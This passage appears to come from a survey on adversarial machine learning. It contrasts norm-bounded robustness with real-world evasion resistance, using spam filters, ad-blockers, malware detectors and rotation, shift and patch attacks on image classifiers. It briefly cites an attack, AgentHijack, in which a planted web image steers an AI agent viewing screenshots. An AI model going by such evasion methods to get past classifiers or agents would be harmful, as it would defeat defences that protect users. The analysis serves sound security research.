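Papers on small changes to images often motivate their work with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to see it. Gilmer and colleagues question why someone who wanted cars to crash would bother. Designing a subtle pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the deployed system or in different light. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, and cars would fail to detect a fallen sign from any angle.

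An attacker needs only as much effort as the easiest way of reaching the goal takes. Suppose a subtle pattern takes 100 units of effort and knocking the sign over takes 1. A better classifier might raise the first figure to 1,000, but the attacker still needs only 1. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions that should have a sign never had one, so the designers of self-driving cars already have to make the cars safe when a sign is missing. If they succeed, a car that merely fails to detect a sign should be safe too.

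The argument depends on how much effort each attack takes, and subtlety is sometimes worth the extra effort. An attacker who wants the trap to last, or who fears arrest, may prefer a pattern that passers-by ignore. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen an attack, but they object to treating it as a rule the attacker must obey.

Online advertising offers a practical example of evasion by the simplest means that work. Some ad-blockers find Facebook's advertisements by searching the page's code for the caption "Sponsored". As Tramèr and colleagues describe, Facebook routinely evades one of them by scrambling the code that produces the caption. Readers see the same page, so the change measured in pixels is zero. Adversarial patterns became worth considering only because ad-blockers began to analyze the rendered page, where scrambling the code doesn't help.

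Evidence from network security supports the same conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using a model's gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. Attackers can make simple changes without knowledge of the model or access to it. Successful intruders seldom publish their methods, so the lack of evidence isn't strong proof, but it is what one would expect if attackers look for the easiest method.

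### When one success is enough

The definition requires only one working input because an attacker often needs only one. The phone thief, for example, has to unlock the phone only once. In other cases, the attacker can reuse the input, as Goodfellow pointed out in his lecture. Tramèr and colleagues designed single patterns that a publisher or advertising network could apply across many pages and advertisements, which spreads the work of finding a pattern over every page that uses it. In a part of his paper with Gilmer that gives his own view, Goodfellow writes that an error's importance for security depends on whether it is easy to find, whether it repeats reliably and whether other models share it. How much of the input space the errors fill usually doesn't matter.

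A single success can also be worth very little. An image that fools a camera from one angle in one light may never work again. If a spam template passes once and then enters the filter's training data, that one delivery has to earn back the template's cost. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer acts only if the benefit exceeds the cost, and Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) apply the same assumption to attackers in general in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

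This is why an imperfect classifier can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often deploy malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker could fool them. They use the detectors where few attackers have much reason to try, for example against known families of malware used by unsophisticated criminals. A norm-bounded test wouldn't show whether this is sensible, because it doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain.

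### Choosing and trying again

Robust accuracy gives the attacker one starting point, drawn at random. Many attackers can use several. If a share r of starting points resist everything the attacker can do to them, and the attacker draws n of them independently, the probability that at least one works is

$$1-r^{\,n}$$

If each try independently fails with probability r = 70%, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Even if r rises to 95%, an attacker who makes sixty tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

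| Share that resist | 1 try | 10 tries | 60 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 75.28%. An attacker who stayed within the allowed perturbation ball but could choose any image would need eleven independent draws for a 95% chance of finding one that the model misclassifies. Some of those images may need no perturbation, because the model gets a few unaltered images wrong.

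An attacker with a copy of the model can test eleven images in private and submit only the one that works, so the defender sees a single input and no failures. Without a copy, the attacker has to try against the live system, where each failure costs something and may expose them. If each try costs k and succeeds with probability q, the average cost of continuing until one works is k/q. Raising resistance from 70% to 95% increases this cost sixfold, from about 3.3k to 20k. That would deter an attacker whose prize is worth 10k but not one whose prize is worth 1,000k.

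In Lowd and Meek's experiment, 27.6% of the runs against the maximum entropy filter failed because the attacker couldn't find a first word that mattered. They say the attacker would at worst need to start from a different pair of messages. If a second pair fails independently of the first, both fail only 7.6% of the time.

These calculations depend heavily on the tries being independent. Most classifiers give the same answer to the same input, so resending a blocked message isn't a new try, and similar messages tend to fail together. Suppose a spammer is equally likely to be selling watches or pills, and the filter blocks every advertisement for watches but lets through 60% of those for pills. On average 30% get through, the same rate as when 70% resist. But ten tries now succeed with probability 50%, instead of the 97% for independent tries. A thousand tries do no better, because half of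 all spammers are selling watches and the filter blocks everything they send.

Dependence can also favour the attacker. Lowd and Meek's spammer uses each verdict to choose the next message, which is far more efficient than picking messages at random. The formula is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on a real attacker's success, but it shows how quickly good average performance can stop mattering when the attacker can choose which messages to send.

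A limit on tries changes the result more directly. When 95% of attempts fail, an attacker who gets three tries succeeds about 14% of the time, and one whom a social network bans after one failure succeeds 5% of the time. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on black-box evasion assumes impractically many queries. They add that some attacks need few queries, so black-box evasion is still a threat. The limit also has to apply to the attacker, not just the account. At a 5% success rate, a thousand accounts with one try each will produce about fifty successes, even if one person owns them all.

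The advertising network in Tramèr and colleagues' study cannot choose which advertisements to start from. It must show the ones its customers paid for, and each one the ad-blocker hides is a loss, even if another gets through. If the ad-blocker still hides 95% of advertisements whatever changes the network can make, readers are spared that 95%. The average success rate across advertisements is therefore the right measure for this attacker, if the tester allows the changes the network would actually make.

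## Whether either property implies the other

Norm-bounded robustness and evasion resistance can each hold without the other. Two small spam filters prove this and show which extra assumptions would connect the two properties.

### Two filters, ranked in opposite orders

Each filter takes two inputs, x₁, the number of flagged words in a message, and x₂, the number of ordinary words, both divided by 10. The spammer's message has four flagged words and no ordinary ones, so its feature vector is (0.4, 0). The tester allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε = 0.3. The advertisement needs at least three flagged words to work, so the spammer must keep x₁ ≥ 0.3.

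Filter A blocks a message when x₁ − 0.5x₂ exceeds 0. The spammer's message scores 0.4, and its distance from the decision boundary is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}}\approx 0.36$$

This is more than 0.3, so Filter A blocks everything in the ball and passes the norm-bounded test. But if the spammer adds eight ordinary words, the message moves to (0.4, 0.8) and scores 0, so the filter delivers it with all four flagged words still in it.

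Filter B ignores ordinary words and blocks a message when x₁ exceeds 0.2. The original message is only 0.2 from this boundary. Deleting two flagged words moves it to (0.2, 0), which is inside the ball and gets through, so Filter B fails the test. However, the edited message no longer works as an advertisement. Every working advertisement has x₁ of at least 0.3, so Filter B blocks it no matter how many ordinary words it contains.

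| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks when | x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 0 | x₁ > 0.2 |
| Distance from the message to the boundary | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Robust at ε = 0.3 | yes | no |
| A working advertisement that gets through | (0.4, 0.8) | none exists |

Changing the budget doesn't correct the ranking. Both filters pass the test when ε is below 0.2, only Filter A passes between 0.2 and 0.36, and both fail above that. Changing the norm doesn't correct it either, because Filter A's boundary is also further away in ℓ1 (0.4 versus 0.2) and in ℓ∞ (0.27 versus 0.2).

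The distance of 0.36 measures a change that no spammer would make. The nearest point on Filter A's boundary is (0.08, 0.16), which no real message can match because it would need 0.8 flagged words and 1.6 ordinary ones. The nearest real message that gets through has one flagged word and two ordinary ones, and it doesn't advertise anything.

Searching for the worst case would still work if the tester searched the right set. Among all messages with x₁ ≥ 0.3 and any number of ordinary words, the tester would find a failure for Filter A and none for Filter B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm ball as a threat model and the choice of norm and radius as part of the modelling assumptions. The tester wrongly assumed both that the spammer could make any change up to 0.3 and that the spammer could make no larger change.

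Malware is similar. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change in any ℓp norm but leaves the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF is a tiny change, but it may break the attack. They call a feature "conserved" if the attacker can't change it by itself without damaging the malicious function. The flagged words are similar for the spammer, who can't use fewer than three, and Filter B depends only on those words.

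Filter B may not be the better product, because it blocks a legitimate newsletter with three flagged words and ten ordinary ones, which Filter A lets through. Evasion resistance doesn't count such mistakes, so a filter that blocks all mail is perfectly resistant. Robust accuracy penalises that filter because the test set includes legitimate messages.

### When robustness gives evasion resistance

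An input is useful to an attacker if they can produce it within their budget and would gain by getting it past the system. Norm-bounded robustness implies evasion resistance if every useful input lies in a ball where the model's output is constant, and that output is correct for the input. The model is then correct on every useful input, so none gets past the system.

Filter A would meet this condition if the mail service rejected every message longer than five words. A working advertisement could then have three to five flagged words and at most two ordinary ones. The furthest from the original has three flagged words and two ordinary ones, at a distance of 0.22, so all working advertisements would lie inside the ball of radius 0.3, where Filter A blocks everything. The robustness result would then guarantee security, but only in combination with the word limit.

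Without the limit, many useful messages lie outside the ball, and the norm-bounded test provides no evidence about whether a filter blocks them. Some are still blocked. For example, Filter A blocks the original message even after seven ordinary words are added.

For images, each ball covers very little of the space of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, and a budget of 8/255 allows each value at most 17 of those levels. One ball therefore contains at most (17/256)³⁰⁷² of all possible images, or about one in 10³⁶¹⁸. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because most possible images are static that no attacker would want. But an attacker who can take a new photograph need not stay near any image in the test set. Even an attacker who starts from a test image may leave its ball by rotating or shifting the image, and Cullen and colleagues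 warn that ordinary ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover such changes.

The model's answer must also stay the same throughout each ball the defender relies on. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes, nobody can search a ball exhaustively, so establishing that the answer stays the same requires a certificate.

### A constant answer can be wrong

Even a certificate shows only that the model's answer stays the same throughout the norm ball. If the true class changes inside the ball, that answer becomes wrong for the inputs whose class has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. The usual kind of adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the true class.

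Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images from handwritten digits. For each original, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. The researchers also made some images by hand. They asked people to label the results and counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the labelers agreed on a new digit.

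With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the program changed the digit people saw in 37% of cases, and the hand-made attack did so in 88%. One model had a certificate at that budget for 87% of test images, but it agreed with people on only 60% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The certificate was valid because the model kept its original answer, but that answer was wrong because the digit had changed.

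A budget of 0.4 was too large for a model to be robust at every digit. The two closest images of different digits in Goodfellow's lecture were 0.76 apart in ℓ∞, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each and lies in both balls at ε = 0.4. To be robust at both digits, the model would have to give that image two different labels.

Lowering the budget avoids this contradiction but leaves the model free to react to larger changes that don't affect the class. An ideal distance would always place two images of the same class closer together than two of different classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. They used handwritten digits because this was the only image task where models had achieved robustness over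 balls of substantial size. They expect the same trade-off to appear in harder tasks if models become robust enough.

An attacker could exploit this kind of error by copying a genuine invoice and changing only the account number. If that change is small as measured by the filter's features, a filter that is robust around the genuine invoice must deliver the fake one too.

### When a norm-bounded failure gives evasion

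A mistake the model makes at a point inside the ball helps an attacker only if it is a mistake the attacker wants and they can produce a real input that has those features, keeps its payload, and gets past the rest of the system. In the earlier toy filter, adding one sales word to the shop receipt caused an error, but no spammer gained from it.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out these conditions formally. Their problem space contains the real objects, such as programs or PDF files, and their feature space contains the vectors that a model computes from them. They ask anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four things:

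- which changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the object must still do afterwards, as checked by automated tests
- what would make it look genuine to a person who inspects it
- which processing it must survive before it reaches the model, such as image compression or the removal of unused code

The main difficulty is turning a feature vector back into an object. An attack in feature space may return the vector of a harmless-looking program, but usually no procedure turns that vector into a program that works. Changing an object also has side effects. To add a call to a system function, the attacker has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the call depends on, and these additions alter other features. A spammer who had to add ordinary words in complete sentences would have the same difficulty. The side effects can raise or lower the score,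 and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results relating attacks on real objects to attacks in feature space. First, an attack on a real object can exist only if a corresponding feature-space attack exists within the limits that real-world constraints place on the features. Second, a real attack must exist if there is such a feature-space attack and the attacker knows how to produce a valid object for every feature vector within those limits. Digital images come close to meeting this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. An attacker who can freely control only some features can restrict the search to those.

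The first result depends on the search limits matching the messages the spammer can send. For Filter B, those limits are whole numbers of words with at least three flagged words. A search within them finds no attack, and the theorem rules out a real one. For Filter A, a search restricted to the ℓ2 ball also finds no attack, but a real one exists outside the ball. The theorem doesn't apply because the ball excludes messages the spammer can send.

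A tester also has to check what an attack returns. At ε = 0.7, the ball around the spammer's message includes 15 real messages that Filter A lets through, but only one is a working advertisement. That advertisement is 0.61 away and has three flagged words and six ordinary ones. The nearest of the 15 is 0.36 away and has one flagged word and two ordinary ones. A program that searches for the smallest successful change would return this useless message and stop. A tester who concluded from it that the failure was harmless would miss the working advertisement.

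### Is norm-bounded robustness necessary?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that resisting changes within an ℓp ball served as a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition for the robustness of image classifiers. Later, when presenting a view opposed to their own, they describe it as necessary for real-world robustness. Filter A confirms that it isn't sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on what "robustness" means.

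If robustness means answering correctly on every input that a person could label, it implies norm-bounded robustness as long as the ball is small enough that the correct label doesn't change within it. Any error inside the ball is then an error that a robust model must not make, whether or not anybody would exploit it.

Filter B fails the norm-bounded test, yet no working advertisement gets past it, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that robustness means keeping attackers out. A fair objection to this example is that the budget is too large. A message with only two flagged words is no longer an advertisement, so Filter B is right to deliver it, and at ε = 0.1 both filters pass the test. But the shop receipt still counts against the claim, because it is still a receipt after one added word. The toy filter's mistake there is a real error inside a small ball, and no attacker benefits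 from it.

A classifier can lack norm-bounded robustness and still resist evasion if attackers can't produce the inputs that fool it. Suppose a spam filter uses the age of the sender's account, which the mail service records. A tester who edits the feature vector directly may find that slightly increasing the age changes the verdict. A spammer can't edit that record, so the failure doesn't help them unless they can wait or buy an older account.

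The necessity claim therefore assumes that the attacker can produce every input in the ball within their budget, that each input keeps its payload, and that the resulting errors are ones the attacker wants. These assumptions nearly hold for someone uploading a banned picture to a website. They can set any pixel, a tiny change leaves the picture recognisable, and any answer other than "banned" will do. Rando and colleagues had image classifiers in mind, and the claim is roughly right for uploaded images. It is much less safe for software, or for objects that an attacker has to hold up to a camera.

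Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues for the claim, but Gilmer and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude that "without certainty about attacker constraints and capabilities", increasing robustness "has no clear relationship to security". They do describe a different defence as necessary, since a model has to withstand an unskilled attacker who applies random content-preserving changes before it can withstand a skilled one who can make the same changes. That is sound, because the skilled attacker can always copy the unskilled one. The same reasoning would make norm-bounded robustness necessary against an attacker who could use every change in the ball, but whether an attacker can do so has to be established for each system.

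### The test set attack

An attacker may not need to change anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can submit inputs like those in the test set.
2. The model misclassifies a share r of them, and r is above zero.
3. Such a mistake gives the attacker what they want.
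4. The attacker can keep trying, or test inputs in private, until one works.

If all four hold, the attacker succeeds after 1/r tries on average, so a defence that raises r lets the attacker succeed sooner. Many defences do raise r. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error on unmodified test images, and conclude that these models are more vulnerable to the test set attack than undefended ones. In the RobustBench figures given earlier, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, and the best undefended model misclassifies 0.5%. An attacker would therefore need about 16 tries on average against the robust model and 200 against the undefended one.

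People with no apparent expertise carry out similar attacks for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures users had posted on Twitter that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures, all made without calculating a perturbation, included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

The first premise excludes attackers with a fixed starting point, such as the advertising network that has to show its customers' advertisements. Gilmer and colleagues test the rules of a proposed attack scenario by asking whether the attacker could usefully submit unmodified inputs. If so, a defence that only addresses small changes leaves the attacker an easier option.

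The third premise is weaker than it looks. Clean accuracy counts both mistakes that help the attacker and mistakes that don't, so a fall in clean accuracy lowers security only when attackers can use the new mistakes. Suppose a filter sees 1,000 advertisements and 1,000 legitimate messages. It lets through 50 of the advertisements and blocks 10 of the legitimate messages, so its accuracy is 97%. A stricter version lets through 20 advertisements but blocks 80 legitimate messages, so its accuracy is 95%. The stricter filter is worse for customers, but the spammer now needs an average of 50 tries to get an advertisement through, up from 20.

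An attacker who wants one particular mistake also needs more tries. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, suggests dividing the error rate r by the number of classes to roughly estimate the chance that each try succeeds. Against a model with 2% error and ten classes, the attacker would then need about 500 tries instead of 50. In speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence, he considers the attack largely ineffective.

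Ordinary errors may also be connected to errors on slightly changed inputs. Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Gilmer and others that, on one artificial high-dimensional dataset, a model with even a small test error must be sensitive to small ℓ2 changes. Neural networks trained on that data were already close to the greatest robustness their error rate allowed, so only a lower error rate could make them much more robust. An attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one input in 100 million. Nobody had shown the same tight relationship for real images.

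### Goodfellow's reply

Gilmer and colleagues treat higher test error as a loss of security, reasoning that a classifier that errs over more of its input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in the same paper because he thinks the ease of finding and repeating an error matters more.

His example is the single-step attack that he helped introduce in 2014. It produces one altered image for each original, so its outputs have zero volume in the input space. But most undefended models are very likely to misclassify each output, and any attacker can reproduce the method. A defence that removed these predictable errors and added a few scattered ones could improve security even though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

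The disagreement largely depends on how the attacker searches. Suppose one filter misses 2% of advertisements at random, and another misses only the 0.1% that have a blank subject line. A spammer who tries advertisements at random needs about 50 attempts to get past the first filter and 1,000 to get past the second. But a spammer who knows about the blank subject line can get past the second filter every time. Gilmer and colleagues' reasoning applies to the spammer who guesses, and Goodfellow's applies to the one who has learned the pattern or can study a copy of the filter.

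Goodfellow would therefore choose a model by approximating the conditions it will face. He writes that assuming attackers are never present is usually too optimistic, and assuming they are always present is too pessimistic. In the comparison that gave the 7.1% threshold mentioned earlier, one of the three models was more accurate on unmodified images than the second and more robust than the third, but at every attack rate one of the other two did better overall.

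In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow accepts that existing robust training doesn't reduce the ordinary error rate and often raises it. But he doubts that reducing it would be enough. He considers a CIFAR-10 model with 2% error and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker finds a misclassified image after about 50 tries and resubmits it for the rest, which brings the total error rate to 99.51%. Keeping that rate to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000, and he suspects that many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to achieve this.

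The consequences of a failed attempt again matter a great deal. An intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failure. Goodfellow therefore thinks a low error rate on disguised faces would deter such intruders, unless their organisation can test faces on its own copy of the system.

A detector of faked images is in a worse position, because the attacker can upload candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk. Many different fakes might damage the same politician, and passing the detector makes a fake more believable.

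Goodfellow's proposed remedy is a model that keeps changing after deployment, so that an attacker can't keep exploiting the same mistake. His simplest version remembers every input and refuses to classify one it has seen before. This stops an attacker from succeeding twice with the same input, which no fixed model can do unless its error rate is zero. He presents it only as a demonstration because legitimate users also send identical inputs, as when two people receive the same email, and because an attacker can add a little noise to each copy. An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't need the noise, because they can collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and use each one once.

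## Image classifiers attacked outside the norm ball

Norm-bounded tests of image classifiers rely on the idea that images a short distance apart look alike, which is true if the distance is small enough. But two images that look alike to a person can also be far apart in every norm, and an attacker who doesn't have to stay inside the ball can use either of them.

### Why pixel distance tracks appearance poorly

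If a handwritten 1 is a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background, shifting the image one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels on the stroke's left edge black and 20 pixels just past its right edge white. Each of these pixels changes by the full range of 255 steps, about 32 times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the original and shifted images is √40, or about 6.3. That is more than twice the distance of 2.83 between a 4 and a 9 that were the closest pair of different digits in Goodfellow's lecture.

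The ℓp distance between two photographs doesn't reliably match how different they look to a person. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any ℓp norm. Raising the bound ε doesn't solve this, because at any given distance from an original, some images look obviously different from it and others would take a person a long time to tell apart from it.

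Distance also fails to distinguish a change of subject from harmless noise. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change of 19 in ℓ2. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any ℓ2 budget includes both or neither. The problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because covering one up takes only a small ℓ2 change. The usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, 3.0, excludes this pineapple, but it also excludes most of the changes a person would overlook.

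### Backgrounds and random lines

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested attacks not confined to the norm ball on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained the classifier to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit despite many attempts.

The test was based on a scenario in which someone wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person on a social network that automatically blocks such pictures. The person must stay recognisable, but the picture can look altered. For MNIST, this meant that the altered image still had to clearly show the original digit.

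The first attack changed only the background. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as foreground if it lay within two steps, horizontal or vertical, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The attack could change background pixels by any amount, and it reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

This definition of the background suits only MNIST, but an attacker could mark the background of a photograph by hand. A larger norm ball wouldn't have helped the defender, because the altered images were so far from the originals in every ℓp norm that a ball wide enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues therefore thought better norm-bounded defences were unlikely to stop the attack.

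The second attack required even less skill. The attacker drew a line across the image at a random angle, submitted the result, and tried another line if the model still classified the image correctly. This required query access but not the model's weights, architecture or training data. The median number of queries before an error was 6.

If every line had the same chance of working, a median of six would mean each worked about 11% to 13% of the time. A site that banned users after one blocked upload would then stop most of these attackers, while one that allowed ten attempts would stop only a quarter to a third.

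These results show that robustness inside the ball didn't protect this model outside it. They don't include a comparison with an ordinary model, so we can't tell whether the training made this one better or worse.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made that comparison for attackers who can only rotate and shift an image. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted the model as correct only if it classified all of them correctly.

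| Images | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one random turn and shift | Accuracy, worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | against ℓ∞ changes | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | against ℓ∞ changes | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained model did far worse than the ordinary one, mainly because of shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digit, the ordinary model kept 89.80% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained model kept 34.13%. When the attacker could only rotate it, both kept just over 70%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training helped slightly, but accuracy was still only 6%, too low to be useful. Engstrom and colleagues did not test an ℓ∞-trained model on ImageNet.

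Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the model might fail on rotated images because rotation cuts off the corners and removes information. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained models on the bordered images. The worst combination still reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

Projected gradient descent, the usual way of searching for errors, also worked badly. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 200 steps over the angle and shift left 62.69% accuracy, while picking the worst of ten random combinations, which requires no gradients, left 20.13%. The model's error rises and falls many times as the angle and shift change, so a search that follows the slope gets stuck at a local maximum. A tester who used only gradients would therefore greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

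Defences designed for these attacks worked much better than ℓ∞ training. Engstrom and colleagues first trained models on randomly rotated and shifted images. They then tried a stronger method, in which they generated ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one the model handled worst. Finally, they combined this method with a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image.

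| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Training on random turns and shifts | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| Training on the worst of ten | 97% | 69% | 53% |
| Worst of ten, with voting | 98% | 82% | 56% |

The defender has to know in advance that the attacker will rotate and shift the image. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ changes, the losses in accuracy were roughly additive, so a defence against one kind of attack left most of the damage from the other.

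Larger models have not removed the problem. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested much smaller shifts on modern networks, including DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on a very large dataset. When an adversary could choose among one-pixel shifts, DINOv2's robustness was below 63%. Another network had a mathematical guarantee against cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other, but it was still far from robust to real shifts, which bring a new column of pixels into view.

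### Patches

An adversarial patch is a region of the image that the attacker can fill with any pattern. Brown and colleagues popularised the idea in 2017 with a printed sticker that, when placed next to another object, made classifiers label the image as a toaster. The patch is conspicuous, and it doesn't need to be designed for a particular photograph.

Even a small patch lies far outside the usual norm balls. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and leaves most subjects easy to recognise, but it contains 75 colour values, each of which can change by the full range. Its ℓ∞ size can therefore be 1, compared with a budget of 8/255, and its ℓ2 size can reach √75, or about 8.7, against a budget of 0.5. The patch is small only in ℓ0, which counts how many values change.

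Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the stickers other researchers had put on stop signs were far from subtle, and counted as small perturbations only when measured in ℓ0. They also cited a result by Rosenfeld on object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture. Moving an unrelated object around the background sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects, so an ordinary object can have an effect like that of an adversarial patch.

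A patch suits an attacker who controls only part of the camera's view or the model's input. In *AgentHijack*, for example, the attacker controls one image on a web page that an agent views through screenshots.

A guarantee for ℓ0 changes of up to 75 values would cover every patch of 5 by 5 pixels. A guarantee for those patches wouldn't cover all such ℓ0 changes, because an ℓ0 attacker can scatter changes across the image. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues wrote that available benchmarks still didn't cover sparse changes, in which a few values change by a lot. They warned that a model robust to changes spread across the whole image may be substantially weaker against sparse ones. Their benchmark includes ℓ0 attacks, but the changed values don't have to stay within one region.

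### Changed labels inside the ball

The norm ball can also be so large that it includes images whose correct label has changed. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits within the ball so that people saw a new digit while a certified model kept its old answer. The size of this problem depends on whether people agree on the new digit, so the design of the labelling study matters.

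To make ℓ0 changes, the program that altered the digits grouped the pixels that differed between the original and the closest image of another digit into clusters, and kept only as many clusters as it needed to produce a new digit. Successful ℓ0 changes altered an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

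Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half untouched and half altered. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Careless labelling therefore can't explain the results for the altered digits.

The ℓ0 attack changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which Madry and colleagues had trained for, the program succeeded in 21% of cases and hand editing in 26%. The closest different digits in Goodfellow's lecture were 0.76 apart, but this doesn't show that a budget of 0.3 is safe, because he compared only digits in the dataset and people can recognise many that aren't in it.

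Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often several models agreed with the new labels people had given the images. Madry and colleagues trained their model against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Binary-ABS is another defence with high measured ℓ∞ robustness.

| Model | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| Madry and colleagues | 0% | 16% |
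| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

The undefended model was wrong about half the time or more, but both robust models were wrong more often. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a model's answer. These percentages come from small samples, since the program succeeded on only 21 of its 100 images at 0.3.

A second experiment makes it more likely that robust training caused the difference. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and found that the models agreed with people less as the budget rose. Even models trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* had reported in 2019 that classifiers trained for ℓp robustness were more vulnerable to label-changing inputs than undefended ones. It also reported the weakness in models without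 such training, which fits the undefended model's errors in the table.

A model can ignore the features that define a digit and still score well on MNIST's test images. Tramèr and colleagues trace this to the way MNIST's makers prepared the images. The digits are centred and straightened, and almost every pixel is close to black or white. As a result, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good predictor of whether an image shows an 8. Changing every pixel by 0.4 barely affects this count, because black pixels stay below one half and white pixels stay above it. A model that relies on such a feature can be both accurate on the test set and robust in ℓ∞, even though the feature has little to do with what makes an 8.

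If this explanation is right, more varied training images should help, and they did to some extent. Models also trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but they still did worse than the undefended model when the training budget was large.

The usual ℓ∞ budgets for photographs, such as RobustBench's 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, appear small enough to avoid most label changes, but they can't be made much larger. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people labeling CIFAR-10 images, and that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel takes a change of 255/255. Any ℓ∞ budget large enough to include that harmless shift would therefore also include images whose label has changed.

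### How far training for one norm transfers

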